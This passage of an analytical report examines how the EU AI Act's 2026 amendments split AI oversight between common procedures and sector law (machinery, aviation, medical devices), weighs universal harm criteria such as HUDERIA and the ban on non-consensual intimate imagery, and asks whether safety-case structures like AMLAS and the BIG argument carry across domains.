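Sector authorities also keep much of the supervision. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This power does not extend to AI in products covered by Annex I, so a national authority would still supervise a medical device built this way. Enforcement can therefore draw on sector expertise even where the procedure is common.

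### How much of the common procedure survives

Machinery is the best available test of what happens when a sector leaves the common regime. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, rather than letting the sector design a new procedure. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the "relevant" technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as its articles on quality management, log keeping, post-sale monitoring and serious incident reporting.

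Civil aviation has been in Section B from the start, and its link to the AI Act is looser. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It must also respect the sector's technical features and not interfere with its existing authorities and assessment procedures.

| | Medical devices | Machinery | Civil aviation |
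|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | A | B, since July 2026 | B |
| Where manufacturers find their AI duties | AI Act and device law | Machinery law, once the Commission has amended it | Aviation law, as the Commission writes new rules |
| What the Commission must do | Specify which AI Act requirements to limit because device law is equivalent | Ensure that machinery law reflects the relevant requirements | Take the requirements into account |
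| Quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports | In the AI Act | On the list to reflect | Not on the list |
| Deadline | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 | New rules apply by 2 August 2028 | None |

On paper, machinery law keeps most of the common procedure. A manufacturer of robot arms will still have to analyse risks, document the system, keep logs and monitor it after sale. Until machinery standards for AI exist, it can also use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements. What changes is mainly which law contains these duties and which authorities apply them. This is awkward for the strong form of the sectoral position, because copying the common steps into machinery law would not help much if AI in machinery really needed different ones. The move makes more sense as a response to duplication.

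The list omits the AI Act's duties for deployers, so a factory that runs an AI-controlled press would no longer have a duty under the Act to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Workplace safety law probably covers some of this. The list also omits the Act's right to complain to a supervisory authority, although the common procedure includes hearing complaints.

Fundamental rights are another weak point. The Commission must add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law, whereas the AI Act's requirements also protect rights. If a warehouse vehicle's camera often fails to detect people in wheelchairs, safety rules can deal with the failure because it is dangerous as well as discriminatory. If the same camera collects more information about workers than it needs, nobody is injured, so a safety law may not treat this as a fault. The amendment requires protection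 consistent with the AI Act, but the Commission will have to decide which requirements are relevant to machinery.

Timing is a further risk, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have already stopped covering machinery and their replacement does not yet exist. If the Commission meets its deadline, there will be no gap, since the duties for products were not due to apply before August 2028. If it is late, as much of the preparation for the AI Act has been, high-risk AI in machinery could be covered by neither set of rules. Later amendments to the AI Act will also not automatically carry over into machinery law.

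Aviation shows how easily a requirement can be omitted from sector law. The original AI Act of 2024 amended aviation law to make the Commission "take into account" AI requirements, but the legislators found in 2026 that this duty did not cover all of the Commission's rule-making powers and had to add it to seven more articles. The wording is looser than "reflect", which may well suit aviation, since the sector has strong authorities and long experience of certifying safety-critical systems. But it allows the Commission to consider a requirement and then leave it out, which "reflect" does not easily allow.

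The sectoral approach also depends on a sector already having a regime. Legislators could add AI requirements to an existing machinery law, but there is generally no comparable law for software that screens job applicants. Employers have to obey discrimination law, but that law does not normally require anyone to assess recruitment software before sale. A retail chatbot is subject to even less sector regulation. A company that adapts one language model for hospitals, factories and recruiters might face established procedures for the first two and none for the third. Supporters of sector regimes can answer that each sector should build a procedure when it needs one, but people would be using the systems while it was being built.

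### The dispute over medical devices

The case for a sector regime is probably stronger for medical devices than for recruitment, since device law already requires evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR that would make them the main framework for AI in medical devices, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. Parliament and the Council were still considering this proposal when they settled the amendment to the AI Act, so the argument about devices moved to the proposed revision.

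Critics had already objected during the earlier negotiations. In March, the health advocacy organisation Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Supporters of the move in Parliament had promised to "mirror" the AI Act's requirements in device law, but the organisation argued that this would not close the gap in protection, in an area where AI directly affects diagnosis and treatment.

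The organisations that test products made a similar argument. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a statement from the association of German technical inspection bodies, warned in September against a "sector exit" for medical devices under cover of the device-law reform. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from independent assessments and MedTech Europe's members would save money from simpler ones, so neither association is a neutral judge of how much assessment patients need.

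MedTech Europe replied to such criticism that moving requirements into device law does not delete or weaken them. The machinery amendment lends this some support, since it shows that legislators can order a transfer with a list of requirements, a deadline and a minimum level of protection. But whether a transfer preserves the requirements depends on its wording. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission's proposal would have it update the annexes of the two device laws "taking into account" the AI Act, which resembles the aviation model more than the machinery one. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD put the effect more strongly, telling RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the AI Act's requirements would effectively move into those annexes. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a device maker could not safely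 assume from the words "taking into account" that every AI Act requirement would be carried over intact.

Another objection is practical. A specialist quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the idea of bringing AI requirements into device law but expected a "disorderly transition" before the benefits appeared. Manufacturers have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing which law will apply by then. They may have to redo some of their work if they start on the AI Act now, or run out of time if they wait.

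Medical devices remain in Section A for now. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* of 4 June welcomed the later date and the power to limit requirements, but said the agreement had not fully resolved the overlap and looked to the device-law revision to do so. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on that revision in December. Parliament's health committee approved its version on 3 December, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes it as largely keeping the Commission's proposal. The same day, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients.

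The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed some of it but criticised what the association saw as lower safety requirements for AI. It suggested lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, rather than for all manufacturers. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, makers of AI medical devices have to plan for both laws.

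## The case for harm criteria that hold in every sector

Supporters of universal criteria argue that a harm should count no matter which law a product falls under. Under sector-specific criteria, an assessment of the warehouse camera could ignore the fact that it collects too much information about workers. Supporters also do not want every limit to depend on what machine builders or recruiters find tolerable.

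Supporters of harm criteria that hold in every sector make three arguments. The first is that people have the same rights in every industry, so an applicant refused because of ethnicity has suffered the same wrong whether a bank or an employer refused them. The second is that some harms are too grave for any sector to decide how much of them to accept. The third is that a general-purpose model has no single sector whose criteria could apply to it. Someone can accept any of these arguments without the others. The first supports a common list of harms, the second supports outright limits, and the third supports criteria that apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

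### Rights and the HUDERIA methodology

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has tried to base a whole method of AI assessment on human rights. Its 2024 convention on AI requires states that join it to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's guidance on how to do this, HUDERIA, is not binding, as the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025) explains.

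The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) has four parts. Assessors study the system's context and list what could go wrong, consult affected people where appropriate, examine each impact in detail, and plan how to prevent or repair it. For each impact, they consider probability and severity. Severity has three components: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people can return to their previous situation).

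These variables apply to different kinds of systems. A missed emergency in triage is grave and often irreversible but may affect few patients. A biased hiring tool does less harm to each applicant but may affect many thousands, and the employer can reverse the harm by reopening applications only until it fills the job. Reversibility also varies between people in the same sector. The Council of Europe notes that some groups may need more effort than others to recover from the same harm. For example, an applicant with savings can withstand a wrongful rejection that causes another applicant to lose their home. A sector profile with one threshold for all applicants would not account for this difference.

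But an assessor who has described a harm in these terms still does not know whether it is tolerable. An early proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, came closer to an answer. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) scored each potential harm by adding three numbers:

- gravity, from 1 for minor or moderate harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, such as loss of life
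- the number of people affected, from 0.5 for up to 10,000 to 2 for more than a million
- likelihood, from 1 for unlikely to 4 for very likely

Totals of 5 or less were low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. A triage aid that is used on 8,000 patients and could possibly cause deaths would score 6.5 (4 + 0.5 + 2). A screening tool that is likely to do serious but temporary harm among 200,000 applicants would also score 6.5 (2 + 1.5 + 3).

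Supporters of universal criteria want this kind of comparison, but making it requires an assumption about how much gravity should count relative to the number of people affected. One step in gravity adds as much to the score as two steps in the number of people, which is roughly a hundredfold increase. The proposal gives reasons for weighting gravity more heavily, but human rights law does not set that ratio, and a different one would change which systems count as high risk. Under the proposal, a score of 8 or more does not automatically fail a system, but the team must consult experts and affected people about whether it can make the risk tolerable. The proposal explicitly tells teams to stop if they cannot establish a legal basis for their system.

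The adopted methodology omits the scores. A confidential, undated draft by the Council of Europe's secretariat, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a uniform approach. Yet it left each state to decide how to combine scale, scope and likelihood, on the assumption that domestic authorities understand their own conditions better. The version adopted in November 2024 only suggests that assessors consider having a method for combining these variables. It lets the authorities or, where applicable, the project team responsible for the system choose between numbers and qualitative judgement. The supporting material in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) lists risk factors and areas of concern but states that these resources do not set minimum standards.

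HUDERIA therefore sets a method and a vocabulary of harm, but leaves others to judge how much harm is acceptable. National authorities may make that judgement, but so may the team that built the system, an arrangement close to the AI Act's treatment of accuracy. One value judgement that does hold in every sector is that assessors should prefer avoiding or reducing a harm to compensating people for it afterwards, so an employer could not treat damages for discrimination as an ordinary running cost.

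The methodology also adds to sector rules instead of replacing them. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default can cite its existing assessments as evidence, but the Council of Europe specifies that these assessments do not replace the rights assessment or merge with it. The bank therefore has to duplicate some work, which is probably familiar to device makers.

A common list of rights does not produce common thresholds, because most rights are not absolute in law. Courts generally ask whether an interference serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it, and the answer depends on the setting. Continuous camera monitoring of staff, for example, may be justified in an operating theatre but indefensible in a changing room. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no such balancing, and supporters of universal criteria want to treat the worst uses of AI the same way.

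### Harms too grave for sector judgement

The AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, manipulation that causes significant harm, and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. No sector body may set a tolerable rate for these practices.

Some of the bans nevertheless depend on the setting. The Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not prohibit the same software in a shop. Its ban on live facial recognition in public places applies to law enforcement and has exceptions, such as searches for missing people. Even legislators who wanted to rule out grave harms centrally had to decide where each technique does the most damage.

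The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban that looks like a better candidate for a universal criterion. It prohibits AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material. The legislators describe the non-consensual material as sexual violence and abuse, and point out that AI makes such abuse possible on a large scale.

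A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to produce this material. It also does so if three conditions are all met: the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible output, producing it takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Deployers are liable only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture adverts does not break the ban, although the generator's provider may have broken it.

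Most of the difficult cases will depend on the safeguards. According to the amendment's preamble, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Two companies might have equally capable image models. One runs its model behind a website, so it can filter requests and outputs, investigate reports and close accounts. The other has released its model for anyone to download and cannot do most of this once a copy is on someone else's computer. Under the preamble, open-source release is a factor in judging whether corrective measures are reasonable. The law may therefore require different safeguards from the two companies, even though the harm is the same.

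The ban therefore gives evaluators a precise definition of the harm but no threshold. The definition covers only realistic depictions and excludes edits that do not increase exposure, such as changing the background of an existing picture. If a tester obtains one prohibited image in 10,000 hostile attempts, the text does not indicate whether that is rare enough, and the answer may change as filters improve. Testing also needs a legal basis, because trying to make a model produce child abuse material could be a crime. The ban allows for compliance testing by exempting conduct for which national law provides a defence.

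This still supports universal criteria more than it may seem to, because what counts as reasonable depends on the system and the provider's control over it, and little on the industry that uses it. The same test applies to a film studio's image tool and a dating app's, and neither industry may decide that a certain rate of abuse is acceptable. The sector matters only in narrow cases. For example, the preamble allows medical professionals to use such depictions for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent.

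Read literally, however, the clause on Section B products exempts high-risk AI in cars, aircraft and now machinery from the AI Act's prohibitions, including this ban. The clause lists the few articles that still apply, and the article on prohibited practices is not among them. The exemption hardly matters for intimate images, which such AI is unlikely to generate, but it could matter more for other prohibited practices.

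### Models without a sector

A developer releasing a general-purpose model may not know whether customers will use it for triage, recruitment or refunds, and a sector profile can apply only after someone has chosen a use. Some dangers also fall outside every profile. For example, a hospital's criteria would cover missed emergencies but probably not whether the underlying model could help someone outside the hospital make a pathogen.

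The AI Act addresses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is one of the few numerical ones in the Act and does not refer to any sector, but it measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to the harm the model may cause.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties. Its safety chapter requires every signatory it covers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The Code leaves the thresholds to providers. Each defines its own measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and explains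 how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Much of the rest of the Code is procedure. Under one commitment, a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets that commitment and offers a detailed checklist. The Code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The European Union confirms in the 2026 amendment that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

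The leading developers' own frameworks also apply regardless of sector. They set capability thresholds. Once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have stronger safeguards. The frameworks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 are most alike on weapons. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability was giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's was giving people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's was helping actors with low to medium resources cause extra harm on a severe scale.

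Even under these criteria, a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, because OpenAI compared the model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas Google DeepMind looked at the additional harm expected in reference scenarios. The companies differed more on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's "High" level was equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, while Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

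The companies did not even agree on whether to treat manipulation as a risk category. Google DeepMind had a threshold for it, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, a few months before the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of its four named risks. Companies revise their safety frameworks often and on their own authority, and the Code does not require their thresholds to converge. So a shared list of severe risks has formed quite quickly, at least for weapons, but there is no shared way to measure any of them.

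The argument from general-purpose models is sound, but it justifies common criteria for only some harms. A hospital can't use a threshold for help with weapons to decide how many emergencies its triage aid may miss. Once somebody has turned the model into a product, most of the harms that evaluators deal with every day occur in a particular setting, and a sector body could in principle write criteria for them.

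### Whether a procedure can be neutral

A deeper objection to separating common procedure from sector criteria is that designing a procedure means choosing whom to consult, what to record and how to break down the results, and each of these choices settles part of what counts as harm.

A hospital that consults only clinicians about a triage aid will hear that overtriage causes crowding, but it may never hear about the patient who lost a day's pay on an unnecessary trip. A retailer that logs its chatbot's answers but not abandoned conversations will have no record of the customers who gave up. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA acknowledges this problem and includes a step for assessors to reflect on how their own background and position affect the harms they can see. But consultation is optional, and the authorities or the project team may decide how to do it.

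A disparity can appear or vanish depending on how the results are broken down. Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 400 applicants, 100 in each of four groups, and the tool selects them as follows.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
| Ethnic group B | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| Both ethnic groups | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

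Suppose one report on a selection tool breaks down results by sex and another by ethnicity, and neither shows a gap. A third report on the same tool, by sex and ethnicity together, shows that women in group A are selected two-thirds as often as men in group A. That would fail the four-fifths rule, the American rule of thumb for selection rates. None of the three reports would show a gap by disability. Audits under New York's bias-audit law can also miss such a gap, because the law requires results by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by disability.

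Data law also affects what evaluators can find. To check for ethnic disparities, a company usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. The EU's 2026 amendment lets deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias. Two retailers could therefore follow the same documentation procedure, but only one that chose to check for disparities could report them.

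Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues describe a related problem, the portability trap, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists value reusable tools, and designers make a tool reusable by leaving out the details of any one social setting. But whether a system is fair depends on those details, so a solution built for one setting can mislead or do harm in another. Their argument about algorithms also applies to paperwork. A template designed for hiring assumes a clear decision and an identifiable person who lost out. It would fit poorly with a triage aid whose advice nurses often ignore, or with software that predicts when a pump will fail.

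This problem is at least as awkward for universal criteria. Equal selection rates are a plausible first check on a hiring tool, but if a triage aid had to rate the same share of 25-year-olds and 85-year-olds as urgent, the clinic would either send home seriously ill old people or fill up with healthy young ones. A numerical threshold is probably the least safe thing for an evaluator to carry from one sector to another.

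Defenders of a common procedure can concede that no procedure is neutral and still keep most of their position. A common procedure can require an organisation to state which groups it compared, which it left out and why, whom it consulted and what they objected to, while leaving the choice of groups and people to each sector. A sector-specific procedure would involve the same value choices, and outsiders would find them harder to spot if every sector recorded them differently.

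This is a good reply, but it works only if someone with the power to object reads the record. It also leaves companies free to choose convenient groups and write a plausible reason. A default list of groups and harms that every organisation must address, or explain why it has not, would remedy this, and such a list is a harm criterion that holds in every sector. The draft of EN 18286 already contains something similar in its common definition of harm and its factors for judging severity. Defenders would do better to accept a short list than to insist that the common layer contain only procedures. Hospitals could still set their own limits for triage errors, but a recruiter with bad figures on ethnicity could not leave them out of the report without explanation.

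## Does the structure of a safety case carry from one domain to another?

A list of harms that every organisation must address is useful only if outsiders can tell how well each one has addressed them. In nuclear power, rail and several other industries, companies show this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. If the same form of argument also works in hospitals, shops and recruitment agencies, it could be the core of a common procedure.

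The usual definition of a safety case limits it to one setting, though. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK defence standard under which a safety case covers "a specific application in a specific operating environment". Anything reusable in a finished case therefore has to be in its structure or its parts.

The safety case structure has spread across several industries. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, railways after the King's Cross and Clapham disasters, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The regulator sets goals and the company argues that it has met them, much as in management-based regulation. This spread shows that very different industries found the structure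 usable, but it doesn't show that an argument written for one industry would hold in another.

### Building a small case

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim about the system. They state the context in which they expect the claim to hold and any assumptions they have not proved. They then break the claim into subclaims small enough to check, explain why the subclaims together establish the top claim, and attach evidence to each subclaim. They also look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if true, and either answer them or weaken the claim.

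Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls a claim a "goal" and shows it as a rectangle. It uses parallelograms for the strategies that divide a goal into smaller ones, circles for evidence, and further symbols at the side for context, assumptions and justifications. The main alternative is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trusted facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. Both notations force the writer to show the reasoning between a test result and a conclusion, which an ordinary test report can leave out.

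A much simplified case for a clinical triage aid might look like this:

- **Top claim:** the aid is acceptably safe for suggesting how urgently adults who phone a group of clinics need care.
- **Context:** these clinics, this version of the software, and a rule that no more than 5% of urgent patients may end up with too low a rating.
- **Assumption:** a nurse considers every suggestion before anyone acts on it.
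- **Argument:** patients are safe enough if the clinics know what can go wrong, the aid makes few dangerous errors, nurses correct enough of them, and someone notices if performance gets worse.
- **Subclaim 1:** the list of hazards is complete enough. The evidence is the record of workshops with nurses and patients.
- **Subclaim 2:** the aid underrates at most 8% of urgent patients. The evidence is a comparison with a panel of clinicians on past calls.
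- **Subclaim 3:** nurses correct at least half of those errors. The evidence is a simulation with planted errors.
- **Subclaim 4:** the clinics will notice any deterioration. The evidence is a plan to review a sample of calls each month, with a rule for switching the aid off.
- **Defeaters:** today's callers may differ from past ones, nurses may check less carefully on busy nights, and the supplier may change the model.

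The safety case meets its limit by a narrow margin. If nurses correct half of the 8%, 4% of urgent patients are still rated too low, which is within the limit. If nurses correct only a quarter on busy nights, the figure rises to 6% and the top claim fails, even though the aid performs exactly as it did in the test. The trial in Kenya, where clinicians seldom followed the model's most serious advice in full, shows why a claim about staff needs its own evidence.

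Now suppose that a retailer wants to adapt this case for a chatbot that answers questions about orders and refunds.

| Part of the triage case | Counterpart for the chatbot | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Acceptably safe for answering customers' questions | The form of the sentence |
| Context | Anyone, at any hour; a limit on costly wrong answers | The headings |
| A nurse considers every suggestion | Nobody reads an answer before the customer does | Nothing |
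| Hazards are known | False refund terms, another customer's data | The workshop method |
| Few dangerous errors | Compare sampled answers with the shop's actual terms | The form of the argument, with a new test |
| Nurses correct errors | Cap the payments the chatbot can make; pass disputes to staff | Nothing; this needs a different argument |
| Deterioration will be noticed | Review a monthly sample; keep a switch-off rule | Most of it |

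The retailer can reuse the order of work and nearly all of the monitoring branch from the triage case, but not the evidence or the branch about nurses. It has to replace the branch about nurses with an argument about limits on what the chatbot can do, and the triage case gives it no reason to think of that argument.

A reused template can also make a case look more complete than it is. A retailer filling in a box marked "human review" may correctly write that staff can read the logs, but that doesn't help a customer who has already acted on a wrong answer. An outside reviewer would need to understand the retailer's business as well as the notation to see the problem.

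### How engineers reuse arguments

The rail signalling standard EN 50129 sets out an explicit system for reusing arguments, with three tiers of safety case. A generic product case covers a piece of equipment that many railways might use, such as an axle counter, which detects whether a train is still on a stretch of track. A generic application case covers a type of installation, such as an automatic level crossing that follows one country's rules. A specific application case covers one crossing, with its own track layout, road traffic and site tests.

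Application conditions link the tiers. The maker of the axle counter might specify a maximum train speed, a limit on electrical interference and a maintenance interval. The crossing's designers need not repeat the argument about the axle counter, but they must show that they meet each condition or pass it on to the railway that will run the crossing. A reviewer can then spend most of their time on the conditions and the site.

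All three tiers belong to one industry, where engineers share most of their hazards and vocabulary. They are good evidence that an argument can be reused from one station to the next, but much weaker evidence for reuse between a hospital and a shop. There is better evidence that components can be reused across industries, since makers of sensors and controllers that comply with IEC 61508 sell the same device to several industries, with a safety manual that states the conditions of use.

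Car suppliers often design a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 lets them develop it as a "safety element out of context", but they have to assume a context and write it down. The maker of a braking controller might assume that the rest of the car will respond to a fault signal within 50 milliseconds. A carmaker that buys the controller must check that assumption against its own design. If its car takes 80 milliseconds, somebody has to change the car or the controller, or show that the delay is harmless.

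Modular safety cases apply the same idea to whole arguments. Each module comes with guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, and engineers may rely on a guarantee only if the host system satisfies its assumptions. Suppose the triage aid includes speech recognition software, and the supplier guarantees that it gets at most 5% of words wrong when adults speak fluent English in a quiet room. This guarantee is of little use to a clinic whose patients phone from the street, unless the clinic retests the software on such calls.

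The argument can also fail in a new domain when all the stated assumptions hold, because the supplier did not think to state something that matters there. A 5% error rate might be acceptable if the errors are spread evenly, but not if they are concentrated in the names of medicines. A supplier that sells mainly to call centres may never have counted those errors separately.

A system is not necessarily safe as a whole just because each of its modules passes individually. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work and specified the assurance each needed. Every guarantee holds only for a declared set of valid inputs, and Tan explicitly makes no claim about the dependability of the whole workflow.

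Aviation is cautious about assessing components separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that hazards lie in a system's environment, so discussing safety makes sense only if that environment is included.

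Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps: describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements, check that those requirements deal with the hazards, specify the system, verify the specification and implementation against the requirements, and assemble the overall case. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and attribute all the failures to the earlier check of requirements against hazards, sometimes along with the steps before it. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

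Verification is probably the easiest step to standardise across industries, and aviation already does it well. The steps that go wrong are the ones that depend most on knowledge of the setting, and a shared template can only remind people to do them. This weakens the case for reusing the structure of a safety case across domains.

### Reusable arguments for AI

Much of the work on AI safety cases comes from the University of York. Its AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021, divides the argument about a machine learning component into six stages:

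1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it inherits from the wider system.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate of missed emergencies in each age group.
3. Show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. Show that the developers chose and trained the model appropriately.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
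6. Integrate the model and show that it still meets its requirements inside the system.

Each stage of AMLAS has a GSN pattern with blanks for the details. The argument for using AMLAS in any industry is that most teams that train a model go through something like these stages. However, AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as an input. A hospital or carmaker can usually derive them from an existing hazard analysis, but a retailer may never have done one. The method is therefore easiest to use in sectors that already have a safety regime.

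The BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", places this material inside a larger case. Habli and colleagues combine four arguments:

- An ethics argument justifies trade-offs between safety and other values, such as fairness and human autonomy.
- A system argument covers hazards in the whole product or service and the means of controlling them, such as monitoring and human oversight.
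- An argument about purpose-specific models uses the AMLAS patterns.
- An argument about general-purpose models covers their capabilities and guardrails, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

The links between these arguments matter as much as the arguments themselves. Habli and colleagues give the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis. One clinical risk is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The safety case should connect this risk to the penalty the model receives in training for such recommendations. A reviewer can then trace a clinical claim to a technical decision and ask whether the penalty was large enough.

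The University of York describes BIG as a cross-domain approach. Habli and colleagues illustrate it with examples from several domains and kinds of AI. These examples show that its headings can fit varied material, but not that a team in a new sector would find the hazards that matter there without the method's designers.

Lee and colleagues offer smaller reusable parts. Their templates are blueprints for a whole case, and their patterns are partial arguments for recurring problems, such as a model that keeps changing or a task with no reliable right answer. When there is no reliable right answer, a company can argue that its system is no worse than whatever it replaces. This argument would suit the applicant screening tool, but it sets a weak standard if the recruiters it replaces were biased. Lee and colleagues note that such baselines often never went through formal certification.

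They apply their approach to one real system, which helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. A single case study can show that a template is usable in the setting where they tried it, but not whether it works equally well in hospitals. The argument for reuse across sectors therefore again rests on the template's structure.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes to automate part of the work by replacing a long document with machine-readable assertions, one for each piece of evidence. Each assertion has six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, a link to the evidence and the context. One example records an accuracy of 0.85 under a specified adversarial attack, and its context field lists the type of neural network, the set of test images and the software version. The example covers only a small part of an operating context because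 it doesn't describe the users, the organisation or the task.

Software then uses rules to combine the assertions as developers assemble a system. Suppose a developer combines two image classifiers by voting, and they score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule would give the pair the lower score, 0.6. However, if these scores are accuracies, the rule may not be conservative enough. If the classifiers fail on different images and the wrong answer wins whenever they disagree, the pair is right on only 40% of images. To reuse evidence about parts, developers need to know how the parts' failures overlap, and the assertions about each part don't include that information.

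Zhao also allows developers to bundle several requirements into one property, such as "truthful", which other people can use without knowing how it is defined. This is convenient for engineers within one company but would be risky across sectors, because a hospital could adopt a retailer's idea of "truthful" without noticing how much error the retailer had accepted. Zhao reports a prototype and a case study of a system that retrieves documents before it answers, in which the software blocked versions that broke a safety policy. The case study tests whether the mechanism can enforce a rule, but it does not test whether an assertion from one sector remains reliable in another.

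### General-purpose models and missing context

All of these methods require someone to describe the setting, which is difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model and can be difficult for the developer's customers too. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the safety of a system in its context of use and "upstream" for the safety of a model apart from any particular application, such as whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

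Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, argue that the development of general-purpose models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are limited to specific contexts. Safety engineers face this problem when they want to build such a model into a critical system. Examples in the paper include conversational assistants in clinics and software that explains an autonomous car's decisions as it drives.

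The retail chatbot's safety case might list every way a refund can go wrong, yet not cover a customer who types that a child has just swallowed some of the cleaning fluid they bought. An older program that looked up orders would have returned an error message, but a chatbot built on a general-purpose model may well give medical advice. The retailer can state in its case that the context is "orders and refunds", but this statement of intent does not limit what the model will do.

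Feakins and colleagues propose extending the BIG argument with upstream and downstream considerations for companies that build closed-source models into safety-critical systems. In practice, the retailer would need evidence from the developer about the model's general behaviour, to combine with its own evidence about customers, likely misuse and the controls around the model. Habli is an author of both this proposal and BIG, the York group's method, so the proposal is not an independent endorsement of BIG.

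The proposal puts the questions in the right places, but the retailer may be unable to answer the upstream ones. It cannot inspect a closed model's training, and Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update a model without the system owner's control. The retailer could insist on a fixed version, repeat its tests after every update, or add a separate, strongly assured component that checks outputs as the system runs, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard. For the chatbot, a guard might recognise medical emergencies and show the number for the poison helpline. Because its job is narrow, engineers can write a conventional safety case for it, but someone must first identify the hazard.

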